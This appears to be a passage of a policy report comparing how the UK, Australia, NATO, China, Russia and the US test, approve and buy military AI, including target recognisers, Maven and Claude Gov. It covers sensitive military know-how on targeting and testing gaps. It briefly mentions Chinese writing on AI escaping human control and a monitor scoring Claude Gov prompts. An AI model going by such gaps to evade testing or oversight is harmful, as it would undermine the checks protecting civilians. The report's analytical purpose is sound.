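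| Annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 | Statute: fiscal 2025 defence act | Congress |
| Assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Statute: fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1533 | Congress, though the Pentagon sets the standards |

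## Rules in allied and other democratic militaries

Britain has closed, at least on paper, the main gap in the American rules, which is that Directive 3000.09 does not clearly cover a separate program that recommends targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, clearly covers such programs. It applies to programs that recognise objects in surveillance footage, tools that propose plans to a commander, and language models for personnel work. It exempts common office assistants if the risk from their output is low. Using such an assistant to compare targets would presumably bring it back under the rules, but someone would have to notice that it was being used that way.

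The same questions apply to every military: who tests the system, whether the testers answer to the buyer, who approves it, who can waive the requirements, whether an updated model must be retested, and whether the public sees the results. Many of the answers can be found in official documents, which record what leaders intended and who is responsible for what. These documents cannot show whether anyone complied. Britain has published a little evidence on compliance.

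### Testing under JSP 936

A British project must define the conditions its AI is designed for. It must then demonstrate the AI across the full range of them, including at the edges and in realistic awkward cases, and show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. For the anti-tank missile, the intended conditions might be open country by day and night, and an awkward case might be a tank half hidden by trees at dusk. Testers would also show the recogniser a street full of buses, where the safe response is to abort.

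JSP 936 requires projects to keep three sets of data apart: one for training the model, one for judging when it has learned enough, and one that a separate team uses to verify it. This stops developers from tuning the model, even by accident, to the data used to verify it. But the verification team may work for the same programme, so it is independent of the developers but not necessarily of the buyer. JSP 936 creates no counterpart to the Pentagon's operational test office. It recommends independent ethics checks for large or risky projects but does not require them.

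The British rule on updates is clearer than the American one, which does not specifically require new tests after retraining. Whenever engineers update a model, such as with new training data, the project team must test its old behaviour as well as the new. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. If engineers retrained a missile's target recogniser on tanks with cages welded to their turrets, they would have to check that it found those tanks and still ignored buses. Users must also take part in testing after retraining.

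Like the American directive, JSP 936 contains no pass mark. Each project sets its own performance targets and must show that it meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces a person or an older program, the project may be able to argue that the AI is at least as good overall, a comparison Horowitz thought people made too rarely.

### Safety cases

British safety practice relies on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. JSP 936 requires projects to analyse any safety risks specific to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system.

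A safety case for the missile might begin with the claim that troops can safely fire it in open country crossed by a bus route. For this to be true, the recogniser must rarely mistake a bus for a tank, and the missile must abort when it finds no clear target. Engineers would support the first point with image tests and the second with test flights and an analysis of the abort software. A reviewer can challenge a specific step, perhaps by pointing out that the test pictures show buses only in daylight.

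The American hazard analysis handles unknown software risks by requiring a set amount of careful engineering. A safety case must show that this engineering supports the claim that the system is safe, which seems a better test. Showing this still takes evidence, and the ministry acknowledges in JSP 936 that, with machine learning, engineers often cannot trace a requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it.

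Safety cases can also become a formality. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The ministry and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who compiled it had assumed an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A team writing a safety case for a popular commercial model could easily make the same assumption.

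JSP 936 bars officials from adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk, and requires them to halt a system whose ethical risks are unacceptable. As in the United States, however, the officials who decide what is acceptable belong to the department that wants the system.

### Who approves, and who can depart from the rules

British projects must rate each use of AI for ethical risk on a five-level scale from minor to critical, and the rating determines who approves it. The organisation responsible, such as the Army, can approve uses with minor or moderate risks. Major risks go to committees that oversee requirements and investment for the whole Ministry of Defence. The most serious go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A cheap programme can therefore require a minister's approval,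 whereas the American statutory test applies automatically only to expensive programmes.

Officials base the rating on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, which is a weakness for targeting software because one safeguard is usually a person. Suppose a program gets ten buildings in every hundred wrong. An officer who catches nine of the errors leaves one wrong building on the list, but a tired officer who catches two leaves eight. A project that assumed an alert officer would rate the program as much safer than it is. JSP 936 requires projects to analyse how they divide work between people and AI, so a conscientious team should find the problem. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for users of a set of AI ethics cards, says the risk assessment toolkit is not available to the general public, so the criteria for the rating are hard for outsiders to judge.

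JSP 936 uses the term "tailoring" for what Americans would call a waiver. The ministry accepts that some AI cannot meet every requirement. A project that departs from one must assess and manage the extra risk, so a serious departure might raise the project's rating and bring in a more senior official. But JSP 936 creates no separate approval for departures and does not require anyone to tell Parliament about them. Its cover note, which is even more relaxed, describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished, and tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

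### The first year of the British system

Each major part of Britain's Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Each organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement on the ethics of its AI, supported by evidence that an auditor could check.

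The officers are a weaker check on bad AI than their title suggests. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first statements, they make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures and that risks reach the right people, but they do not develop, test or certify anything. Like SUBSAFE, this arrangement allocates duties clearly, but it gives the officers no power like that of SUBSAFE's safety office, which can stop a submarine's certification.

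The ministry described its own progress as "at a formative stage". The biggest problem across the statements was a shortage of qualified people, which is a serious problem for a system that needs a separate verification team. The ministry also concluded that oversight matched the amount of AI each organisation was using. Outsiders cannot check this, because the report quotes only fragments of the statements. It does not count AI systems, failed tests, tailored requirements or halted projects. It ends by promising action on "the report's recommendations" but does not list them.

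The UK Ministry of Defence has a panel of experts on AI ethics, including some critics, but it met in February 2025 and then not again until December. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that officials were considering updating the policy and that members asked to meet more often. Members wanted the new version to address the ethical risks of not using AI. They also wanted people to have established ways of disagreeing with the machine, which would be a direct remedy for automation bias.

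Outside assessors have found the rules sounder than the means of applying them. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the text of JSP 936 in June 2026, without auditing projects, and identified eight areas of difficulty, including what counts as adequate evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the duties to monitor AI in service and to check it again after changes had not yet become concrete terms in the ministry's contracts. This could make the retesting rule hard to enforce, since a supplier might refuse to hand over training data or pay for new tests if its contract does not mention them.

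Procurement is getting faster. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for software and AI contracts. The ministry had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. Three months may be enough to test a model well if the ministry already understands it, but the team would need test data and staff ready on the first day. CSIS proposes a quick retest for routine retraining and a full one for larger changes, such as a new kind of mission. That seems sensible, provided somebody tracks the cumulative effect of the routine changes.

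The most promising development is probably the AI Model Arena, a pilot that the ministry launched in November 2025 with the British company Advai. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026) reports that the arena measures models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This partly answers Khlaaf and West's complaint that suppliers define the tests. But CSIS found that the arena had no permanent status and no set process for using its results in checks after a model enters service.

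The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised version appears to have been published by early December. The clearest recent signal from the ministry's leaders was a message to personnel in June. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and senior leaders wrote about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries.

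### Legal reviews of weapons that change

JSP 936 is departmental policy, so the ministry can rewrite it, but the legal weapons review under Article 36 is a treaty duty for Britain, Australia and the other parties to Additional Protocol I. More than 170 states are parties, but for much of the past decade specialists knew of only about 20 that regularly carried out such reviews. Others may do so in private.

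The duty to review new weapons is hard to apply to software. The treaty covers a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare but, as Goussac and Boulanin point out, defines none of these terms. If a supplier retrains a recogniser every month, it is unclear whether each version is a new weapon. A lawyer could reasonably say no if the changes were small, and treating every version as new would require a much larger legal staff. Goussac and Boulanin add that rapid, repeated development fits badly with a legal review that takes place at one point in a linear procurement process.

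To review a weapon that learns, lawyers need error rates from tests that match the intended use, and a rule for when a change requires another review. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims and turn broad principles into acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because after its first battle it may differ from the version the lawyers approved. They could perhaps review fixed limits on its behaviour instead, as the Defense Science Board suggested for testing electronic warfare equipment.

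The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in March 2026, affirms Australia's legal duty to review all new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It also requires AI to follow values-based principles and to have controls in proportion to the risk. But an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that the policy does not yet define an operational standard for commanders who receive a target recommendation from AI.

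The article describes a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's model has recommended. It argues that Australian officers in this position in practice apply whatever standard the ally built into the tool. British policy is stricter, because the responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. It is unclear whether an officer could establish that for a secret American model.

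Legal scholars have not settled whether a change to the model behind decision-support software requires another legal review. The Cove article calls on Australia to publish what would trigger one. It also suggests that units flag recommendations from recently updated models. The flag would not stop a strike, but it would change the unit's records and prompt a review afterwards. The proposal is modest but useful, because it would help investigators connect a run of mistakes with a particular version of the model.

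### NATO, Japan and India

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The alliance leaves most buying and testing to its members. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard when Britain issued JSP 936 in November 2024. A common certificate could spare allies from repeating each other's tests, but it would be less useful if it certified a supplier's paperwork without giving commanders any information about error rates.

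Allies share principles for military AI but apply them differently. According to Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, NATO officials have acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI. If two allies' software labels the same image a rocket launcher with 85% confidence, one country's rules might let an officer act on that score, while the other's might require a second source. Even if both countries had tested their own systems properly, each could still be surprised by what the other does.

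Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of defence equipment that contains AI. They sort projects by risk and require legal and technical reviews for the riskier ones. Early review helps because engineers can still change the design cheaply. But because the guidelines are written for research and development, they are poorly suited to a finished commercial model that a headquarters buys.

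India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024. It gives evaluators a common list of qualities to examine (reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy), but it is not a rule that can stop a purchase. According to Kreps, India deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in the same year, before it had fully codified the procedures for using it. A military can therefore write sound principles and, at about the same time, field a system before finishing its procedures, though this does not show that Akashteer was unreliable or that anyone broke the framework.

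### What international declarations add

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously for defined uses throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning, they should make sure its critical safety features do not get worse. The declaration is not legally binding, has no inspectors and leaves each state to decide how much testing is enough.

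Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and France. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Australia as an endorser too. China, Russia and India had not joined. The states that have promised to test are therefore mostly American allies and partners, several of which already had similar principles.

A separate series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the Netherlands in 2023. At the second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, supported the Blueprint for Action, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration, and the United States and China declined. These texts regularly mention legal reviews and testing, which may help a defence official seeking money for a test range,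 but the texts give nobody outside the country a way to find out whether the tests took place.

Goussac and Boulanin studied public documents and interviewed officials, but still found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they speed up purchases. Reliability and safety was among the most common principles in the nine national and international documents they compared. These governments evidently agree that military AI should work, even if they disagree about other things. The table compares what the published rules require in practice, and includes the American rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

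| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover software that only recommends targets? | Not clearly under Directive 3000.09, unless it is part of a weapon | Yes | Yes, under general AI policy | Yes, under general principles |
| Who tests? | Engineers and service test agencies | The project, with a separate verification team | Detailed AI procedures not yet public | Mainly member states |
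| Must testers be independent of the buyer? | The operational test office supervises programmes on its oversight list | No | No published AI-specific rule | Members decide |
| Who approves? | Senior officials, for certain autonomous weapons | Depends on risk, up to ministers | No detailed approval levels in the published summary of the policy | Members decide |
| Can officials set requirements aside? | Yes; waivers of the directive require notice to Congress | Yes, by "tailoring" after a risk assessment | The policy can change, but the treaty duty of legal review remains | The principles are political commitments |
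| Must an updated model be retested? | "Appropriate" tests, with specific triggers for some changes | Yes, for old and new behaviour | No published trigger for a new legal review of decision-support software | Certification standard in development in late 2024 |
| What is public? | The directive, but no count of reviews or refusals | JSP 936 and a summary of the first annual statements | The policy | The principles |

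## China and Russia: evidence from tenders, journals and fielded weapons

Neither China nor Russia publishes test reports comparable to those of the American operational test office. As parties to Additional Protocol I, both must review new weapons, but they don't publish those reviews either. Researchers have to rely on tenders, articles that officers write for one another, and wrecked drones. Tenders show that someone wanted to buy a targeting program and articles show what an officer worried about, but they don't show whether the program worked or what any unit did. Researchers have far more tenders and articles from China than from Russia, while the best evidence on Russia comes from the war in Ukraine.

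### How the PLA tests and accepts equipment

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, has formal rules for testing its weapons. Xi Jinping signed new testing regulations in February 2022 as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) describes the regulations, which have 56 articles, as the fundamental rule for such testing. According to Grevatt (2022), they are meant to make military technology developed in China more capable. Chinese writers on testing distinguish performance tests from operational tests, roughly as the Americans distinguish developmental from operational testing.

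China seems to have published only outlines of such regulations. When new rules on buying equipment took effect in November 2021, Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez noted in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that very few details had emerged. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control and acceptance among the subjects of another set of regulations, in force since March 2025, but doesn't give the rules themselves.

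The Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023) govern how military representatives, the inspectors whom the PLA stations with its suppliers, accept finished products. They may inspect a product alone, together with the maker, or through a qualified outside laboratory, but they must always reach their own verdict. If a batch fails, the maker must find and correct the cause before resubmitting it. If it fails again, the representatives reject it, suspend inspections and ask their superiors to stop accepting the product. A serious fault in equipment that troops already have can also stop acceptance.

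This means Chinese inspectors can refuse a product, which the American test director cannot do. But they check whether the product matches its contract and approved drawings, which would reveal a badly made missile but not necessarily a badly designed one. The difference matters more for software, because every copy of a target recogniser is the same unless it has been corrupted. Inspecting each batch would catch a corrupted copy but not a model that mistakes buses for tanks.

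The standard requires approval for changes to a product's technical configuration. It does not mention AI. Retraining a model ought to count as such a change, though an official could read the standard otherwise. If the authority in charge agrees, some inspections can wait until troop training, after the equipment has left the factory. The product gets its final certificate only when it has passed every inspection.

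The representatives are independent of the factory but not of the buyer. The Army bureau that drafted the standard, for example, belongs to the Army's equipment department. China appears to have no counterpart to the American test director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

Chinese specialists have themselves criticised the tests. *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* (2025), a paper on choosing what to measure in operational tests, says some of them are really performance tests in extreme environments. An example would be firing the anti-tank missile in bitter cold at a tank that nobody had tried to hide. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme that struggled to share its masses of test data, partly because nobody had settled what could be shared or how to label it. That paper comes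 from a PLA unit and an air force representative office, so its criticism comes from people close to the work.

Simulation is one proposed remedy. *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports that a digital trial was quicker and cheaper than a live one. It could also let testers try many more scenarios than they could stage on a range. But a simulation contains only the enemy tricks that its designers thought of.

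Rules made specifically for AI seem to be at an early stage. In *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) were still exploring basic strategies for testing groups of intelligent machines, which may behave together in ways that testing each one alone doesn't reveal. In November 2025, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control published *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*. This is a professional association's standard, so it doesn't bind the PLA.

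### Corruption among the buyers

The Equipment Development Department issued its acceptance standard on 17 July 2023. Nine days later it publicly asked for tips about corruption in equipment procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period and was defence minister by then. He lost that post in October 2023, and in June 2024 the party expelled him, accusing him of taking and paying bribes and of corrupting the equipment sector.

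These cases don't prove that anyone faked a test, since a supplier can bribe its way to a contract and then deliver a product that passes honestly. But they do weaken confidence in the acceptance certificate, which both the supplier's chief and the head of the military representatives' office must sign or stamp. Requiring both signatures is a safeguard when the signers have different interests, but a bribe gives them the same interest.

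In January 2024, people familiar with American intelligence told Bloomberg that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel. This is the best-known claim about faulty equipment, but outsiders have not been able to confirm it. If it was true, an honest inspector could have found the problem by sampling the fuel. Dishonest testing of AI would be much harder to detect, because a supplier could choose easy test pictures, or train the model on the pictures the inspectors planned to use, and the score would look genuine.

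The purge could make some officials refuse to sign for a system they don't understand, in case someone later asks why they approved it, and could lead others to hide a failure for the same reason.

### What the tenders show

Most counts of Chinese military AI purchases come from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Its *Harnessed Lightning*, published in October 2021, analysed 343 AI-related contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. AI made up a small fraction of their purchases.

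McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, assembled a larger set of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related ones, and checked a portion by hand. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Between May and December, the PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, a rise of 20% (the study reports 16%, which doesn't match its own counts). Comparing 343 with 2,857 would not give a valid growth rate, because the two studies covered different lengths of time and different buyers.

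The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were prominent among the biggest winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Young firms may bring better software but also less experience with military inspection. The PLA also bought some test and evaluation technology, so it is at least spending money on ways to check its AI.

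Requests for proposals are a better guide than award notices to what the PLA wants AI to do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for decision-support systems for targeting in the air, at sea and in space. Many of the requests had deadlines of three to six months.

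None of the documents concerned a major weapon, and many of the budgets were small, so the deadlines are less alarming than they sound. Probasco and colleagues read the documents as signs of experiment and prototyping. A cheap prototype can serve as a test, since it lets an army find out what fails before it spends much money. The danger is that a unit might keep using the prototype because it was already there. The requests don't show how often that happens, and Probasco and colleagues state that they have no information on how the systems performed in tests or operations. Other researchers would also struggle to check the work, because the documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

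### What military authors worry about

Chinese defence specialists are fairly open about the problems of military AI when writing for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and those in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the rest came from civilian academics or gave no affiliation.

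Several authors argued that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Some complained about the cost of trials or the lack of agreed standards, and some pointed out that trials could be dangerous. They proposed standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. They also wanted suppliers to test each part, such as a sensor or data link, and the whole network to be tested afterwards, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

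They also worried about data, because China has not fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises are smaller and less intense than combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Even a war might help less than expected, because in the confusion of battle it is hard to establish what a sensor detected, and so to label the image correctly for training.

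Many of the 59 articles warned that unreliable AI could hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake, and that soldiers would not use systems they distrusted. But Bresnick selected these articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how worried a typical officer is. He also counted some recommendations as admissions of weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is a reasonable reading, though some calls for better sensors may not have been meant as criticism.

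More recent writing also covers the faults of language models. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. The writers of these pieces discussed invented answers and "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking at anything the software has not shown them. They also worried about errors so unlike human ones that operators would miss them. Automation bias would make the invented answers and the strange errors more dangerous. The proposed remedies included standard courses on AI and a library of worked examples for officers.

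The two reviews seem to disagree about escalation. Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought new technology could make war between major powers more likely, while Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or AI escaping human control. The choice of articles may explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for AI paired with "weapon", "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to turn up people who think about escalation. Wang and colleagues used mainly technical journals. They add that the PLA may keep discussions of these risks in classified publications or leave them to civilians.

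Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found concepts for using AI to speed up targeting decisions and help machines cooperate, but no evidence of concrete applications. Lindsay would expect roughly this pattern, with AI doing best in the parts of an army that resemble an office. The pattern may also reflect secrecy, since an army has less reason to publicize a new targeting system than an improvement in logistics.

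### Is China reckless or cautious?

Some Western observers expect China to field AI recklessly, but the tenders are weak evidence that it has. Three months for a prototype is not especially fast when the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Still, Xi has told the PLA to speed up its adoption of AI, and many Chinese authors see a rare chance to overtake the United States and tend to think that China is behind. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile state that is behind but still has a real chance of winning is the one most likely to gamble.

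On the opposite view, a party that insists on controlling its army will be wary of machines it cannot control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quotes Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's Air University, who found Chinese policymakers wary of adopting generative AI without careful testing. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralised command may also inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems. A program that gives a junior officer options within seconds is of little use if the officer must wait for a superior to choose.

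Yet distrust of people can increase reliance on machines, as Horowitz expects in some autocracies. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or making an operational decision on their own. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for this. If so, it would be relying on officers whose judgement it doubts to catch the software's mistakes.

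Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles devoted to whether its AI is politically reliable, which one might also expect a party army to study. They suggest that the military may simply assume that it is. So far, this counts somewhat against the idea that party control makes the PLA unusually careful.

The journals make it unlikely that China is reckless out of ignorance, because Chinese specialists know the main ways military AI can fail. The articles don't show whether the specialists' superiors act on that knowledge. A cancelled programme, with an honest account of why it was cancelled, would be better evidence of caution than many more articles.

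### Russian state trials and the ways round them

Under Russia's formal procedure, the manufacturer tests a weapon first, a government commission then runs state trials, and the defence ministry decides whether to accept it into service. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, Russia listed trials of prototypes in realistic conditions among the ways to keep autonomous weapons under control, along with limits on their targets, area and time of operation. It opposes a new treaty on these weapons and wants each state to choose its own form of control.

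Trial results rarely become public, but some did for the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle that Russia tried in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute told a conference that operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The military still formally accepted the vehicle in January 2019. The makers may have fixed the radio link by then, but there seems to be no comparable public account of a second trial. The Uran-9 did not choose its own targets, so the case is evidence about Russian procurement rather than about AI.

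The war in Ukraine opened quicker routes for getting equipment to Russian troops. They have used many drones that volunteers or small workshops built, and others sold in ordinary shops. According to CSIS, Russian drone units now also use Glaz/Groza, a set of battlefield programs that civilians developed in response to demand from the front. Moscow has meanwhile largely shelved a command system that it had been developing for 20 years, and is building another, called Svod.

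Soldiers understandably preferred the informal product, which they could try at once, complain about to the developers and drop if it was useless. A state commission offers none of those options. Trial by users is a real check on software that crashes or shows a drone in the wrong place, but a much weaker one on software that picks the wrong target.

### The V2U drone

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is the most important test case for how far that process has gone. CSIS calls the drone fully autonomous and considers Russia the closest to "end-to-end autonomy", in which a drone would receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify a target, and decide how to strike it.

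CSIS is not quite consistent about whether the V2U has end-to-end autonomy. It states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. "Fully autonomous" may be the less demanding term. Under Directive 3000.09, for instance, a drone could count as an autonomous weapon system even if a person had planned its whole route. CSIS cites no wreckage or recovered software for its description of the V2U.

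In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of parts from the V2U drone. The parts included a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small processor that can run image recognition on board. The service also reported that the drone could search for and select targets by itself.

The V2U's parts give it enough computing power to select its own targets, but the same computer could be there only to keep the drone locked on to a tank that an operator had already chosen. To establish that the drone selects targets itself, investigators would need its software, or recordings of flights in which it searched for targets without a radio link. Ukraine may have such evidence and be keeping it secret. On the public record, autonomous target selection is a plausible claim by a well-placed intelligence service whose country is a party to the war.

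Wreckage is also a poor guide to reliability. A drone that explodes on its target leaves little to examine, so investigators mostly recover drones that crashed, ran out of power or failed to detonate. Counting failures among recovered drones would therefore overstate how often the V2U fails.

Russia may not know the error rate either. A drone that has flown beyond its radio link can't send back pictures of the target it selected. Unless another aircraft films the strike, its makers learn only that it did not return, and they can't tell whether it hit a tank or a bus. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement, which is probably close to the truth for drones with a video link.

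## How the Pentagon buys AI and who checks it

The Pentagon reveals far more about its purchases than the Chinese or Russian armed forces do, so outsiders can partly check whether it follows its own testing rules. Most of those rules apply to weapon programmes, but much of the AI that American troops now use came from outside those programmes. The offices that might have tested it anyway have lost staff.

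### How AI reaches users

One way the Pentagon can buy AI is through prototype agreements, which Congress exempts from most of the ordinary purchasing regulations. The exemption attracts companies that have never worked for the military. A successful prototype can lead to a production order without a new competition. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agreement's purpose was to integrate and optimise AI across the department. That is too broad to test, because an operational tester needs to know who will use the model and for what. A prototype also has no full-rate production decision that a bad test result could delay.

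An office can instead subscribe to a model, as it would to word-processing software. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil site offers commercial models to its staff. The main check on models obtained this way is the authority to operate, a security approval. Officials had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for secret work, and had given Claude the highest cloud certifications for unclassified data, but these security checks did not measure how well Claude would compare two targets.

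A contractor can also add a model to software that the military already has. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a government version of Claude, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes something similar in the Army, where the office in charge of a vehicle usually also manages any AI targeting aid for it and plans the tests around the vehicle. This can work well, because the AI is tested as part of the larger system. The imagined missile's image recogniser, for example, would at least fly on the missile during operational testing. It works less well if a contractor puts a new model into a platform that has already passed its tests, because someone then has to notice the change and ask for more tests.

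| Route | Checks that normally remain | Checks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement | Security approval; legal review and Directive 3000.09 if the product is a weapon | Milestones and the statutory operational test |
| Subscription | Security approval | Nearly all weapon testing |
| Addition to an existing platform | The platform's own test plan, if someone updates it | A separate test of the new model |

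Bypassing the normal process can still produce good evidence. The Navy's Task Force 59, set up in 2021, bought commercial drone boats with software that spots unusual activity at sea. According to Courtney, it deliberately avoided the usual acquisition steps and learned much faster what sailors needed. But a wrong entry on a target list may do much more harm than a false alarm from a surveillance boat.

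### Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, took about nine years to become a formal programme. It began in 2017 as an attempt to label objects in drone video automatically. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which shows detections and other intelligence on one screen, where staff can choose targets and pass them to units. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) explains that Maven has relied mainly on image recognition and only recently added large language models, including Claude.

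Prototype contracts can grow large. According to the Pentagon's contract notices, the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a Maven Smart System prototype in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later.

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it its own budget line and makes it easier to audit. How much testing it gets depends on its acquisition pathway. On the software pathway, the statutory operational test would not automatically apply. Congress has ordered an assessment of major AI systems, and Maven is used widely enough to qualify, but the assessment is not due until January 2028.

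By then, commanders were using Maven in the war with Iran. Testers could still have found faults, but few officials would switch off targeting software in the middle of a campaign. The Army ran a useful check in 2024, when the 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven's identifications with those of human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry know of no public figures since then, and write that the Pentagon has no independent benchmarks for measuring whether Maven has improved.

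### What a contract can secure

A supplier normally has to hand over only what its contract requires, so the people who write the contract decide much of what testers can do later.

Suppose the Army buys the missile's image recogniser from a software company. The testers need pictures that the company did not use in training. Courtney notes that the operational test office's manual requires this. But the testers can confirm that the company did not use the pictures only if it discloses its training data, or if the Army takes new pictures and keeps them to itself. They also need the exact version that troops will receive, and permission to run it thousands of times and try to fool it.

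The arrangement for Claude was fairly good for testers in this respect, because they could examine a fixed model that users would keep until officials chose to replace it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that an installed copy of Claude does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read military users' prompts. A new version has to replace the old one completely. NSPM-11 now requires contract clauses with a similar aim. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the clauses must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system.

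The Pentagon also uses contracts to speed up delivery. The January 2026 AI strategy makes its 30-day target for new models a "primary procurement criterion". A company that wants the work therefore has more reason to deliver quickly than to explain what its new model does worse than the old one. Courtney proposes an AI bill of materials, a standard list of what went into a model, which could at least show testers what had changed.

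Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts did not secure the right to do so. Those data include the software's mistakes, which would be excellent material for the next test. With Claude Gov, the supplier lacked information. A monitor scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. There are good security reasons for this, but it means the company will not learn of most failures unless a user reports them.

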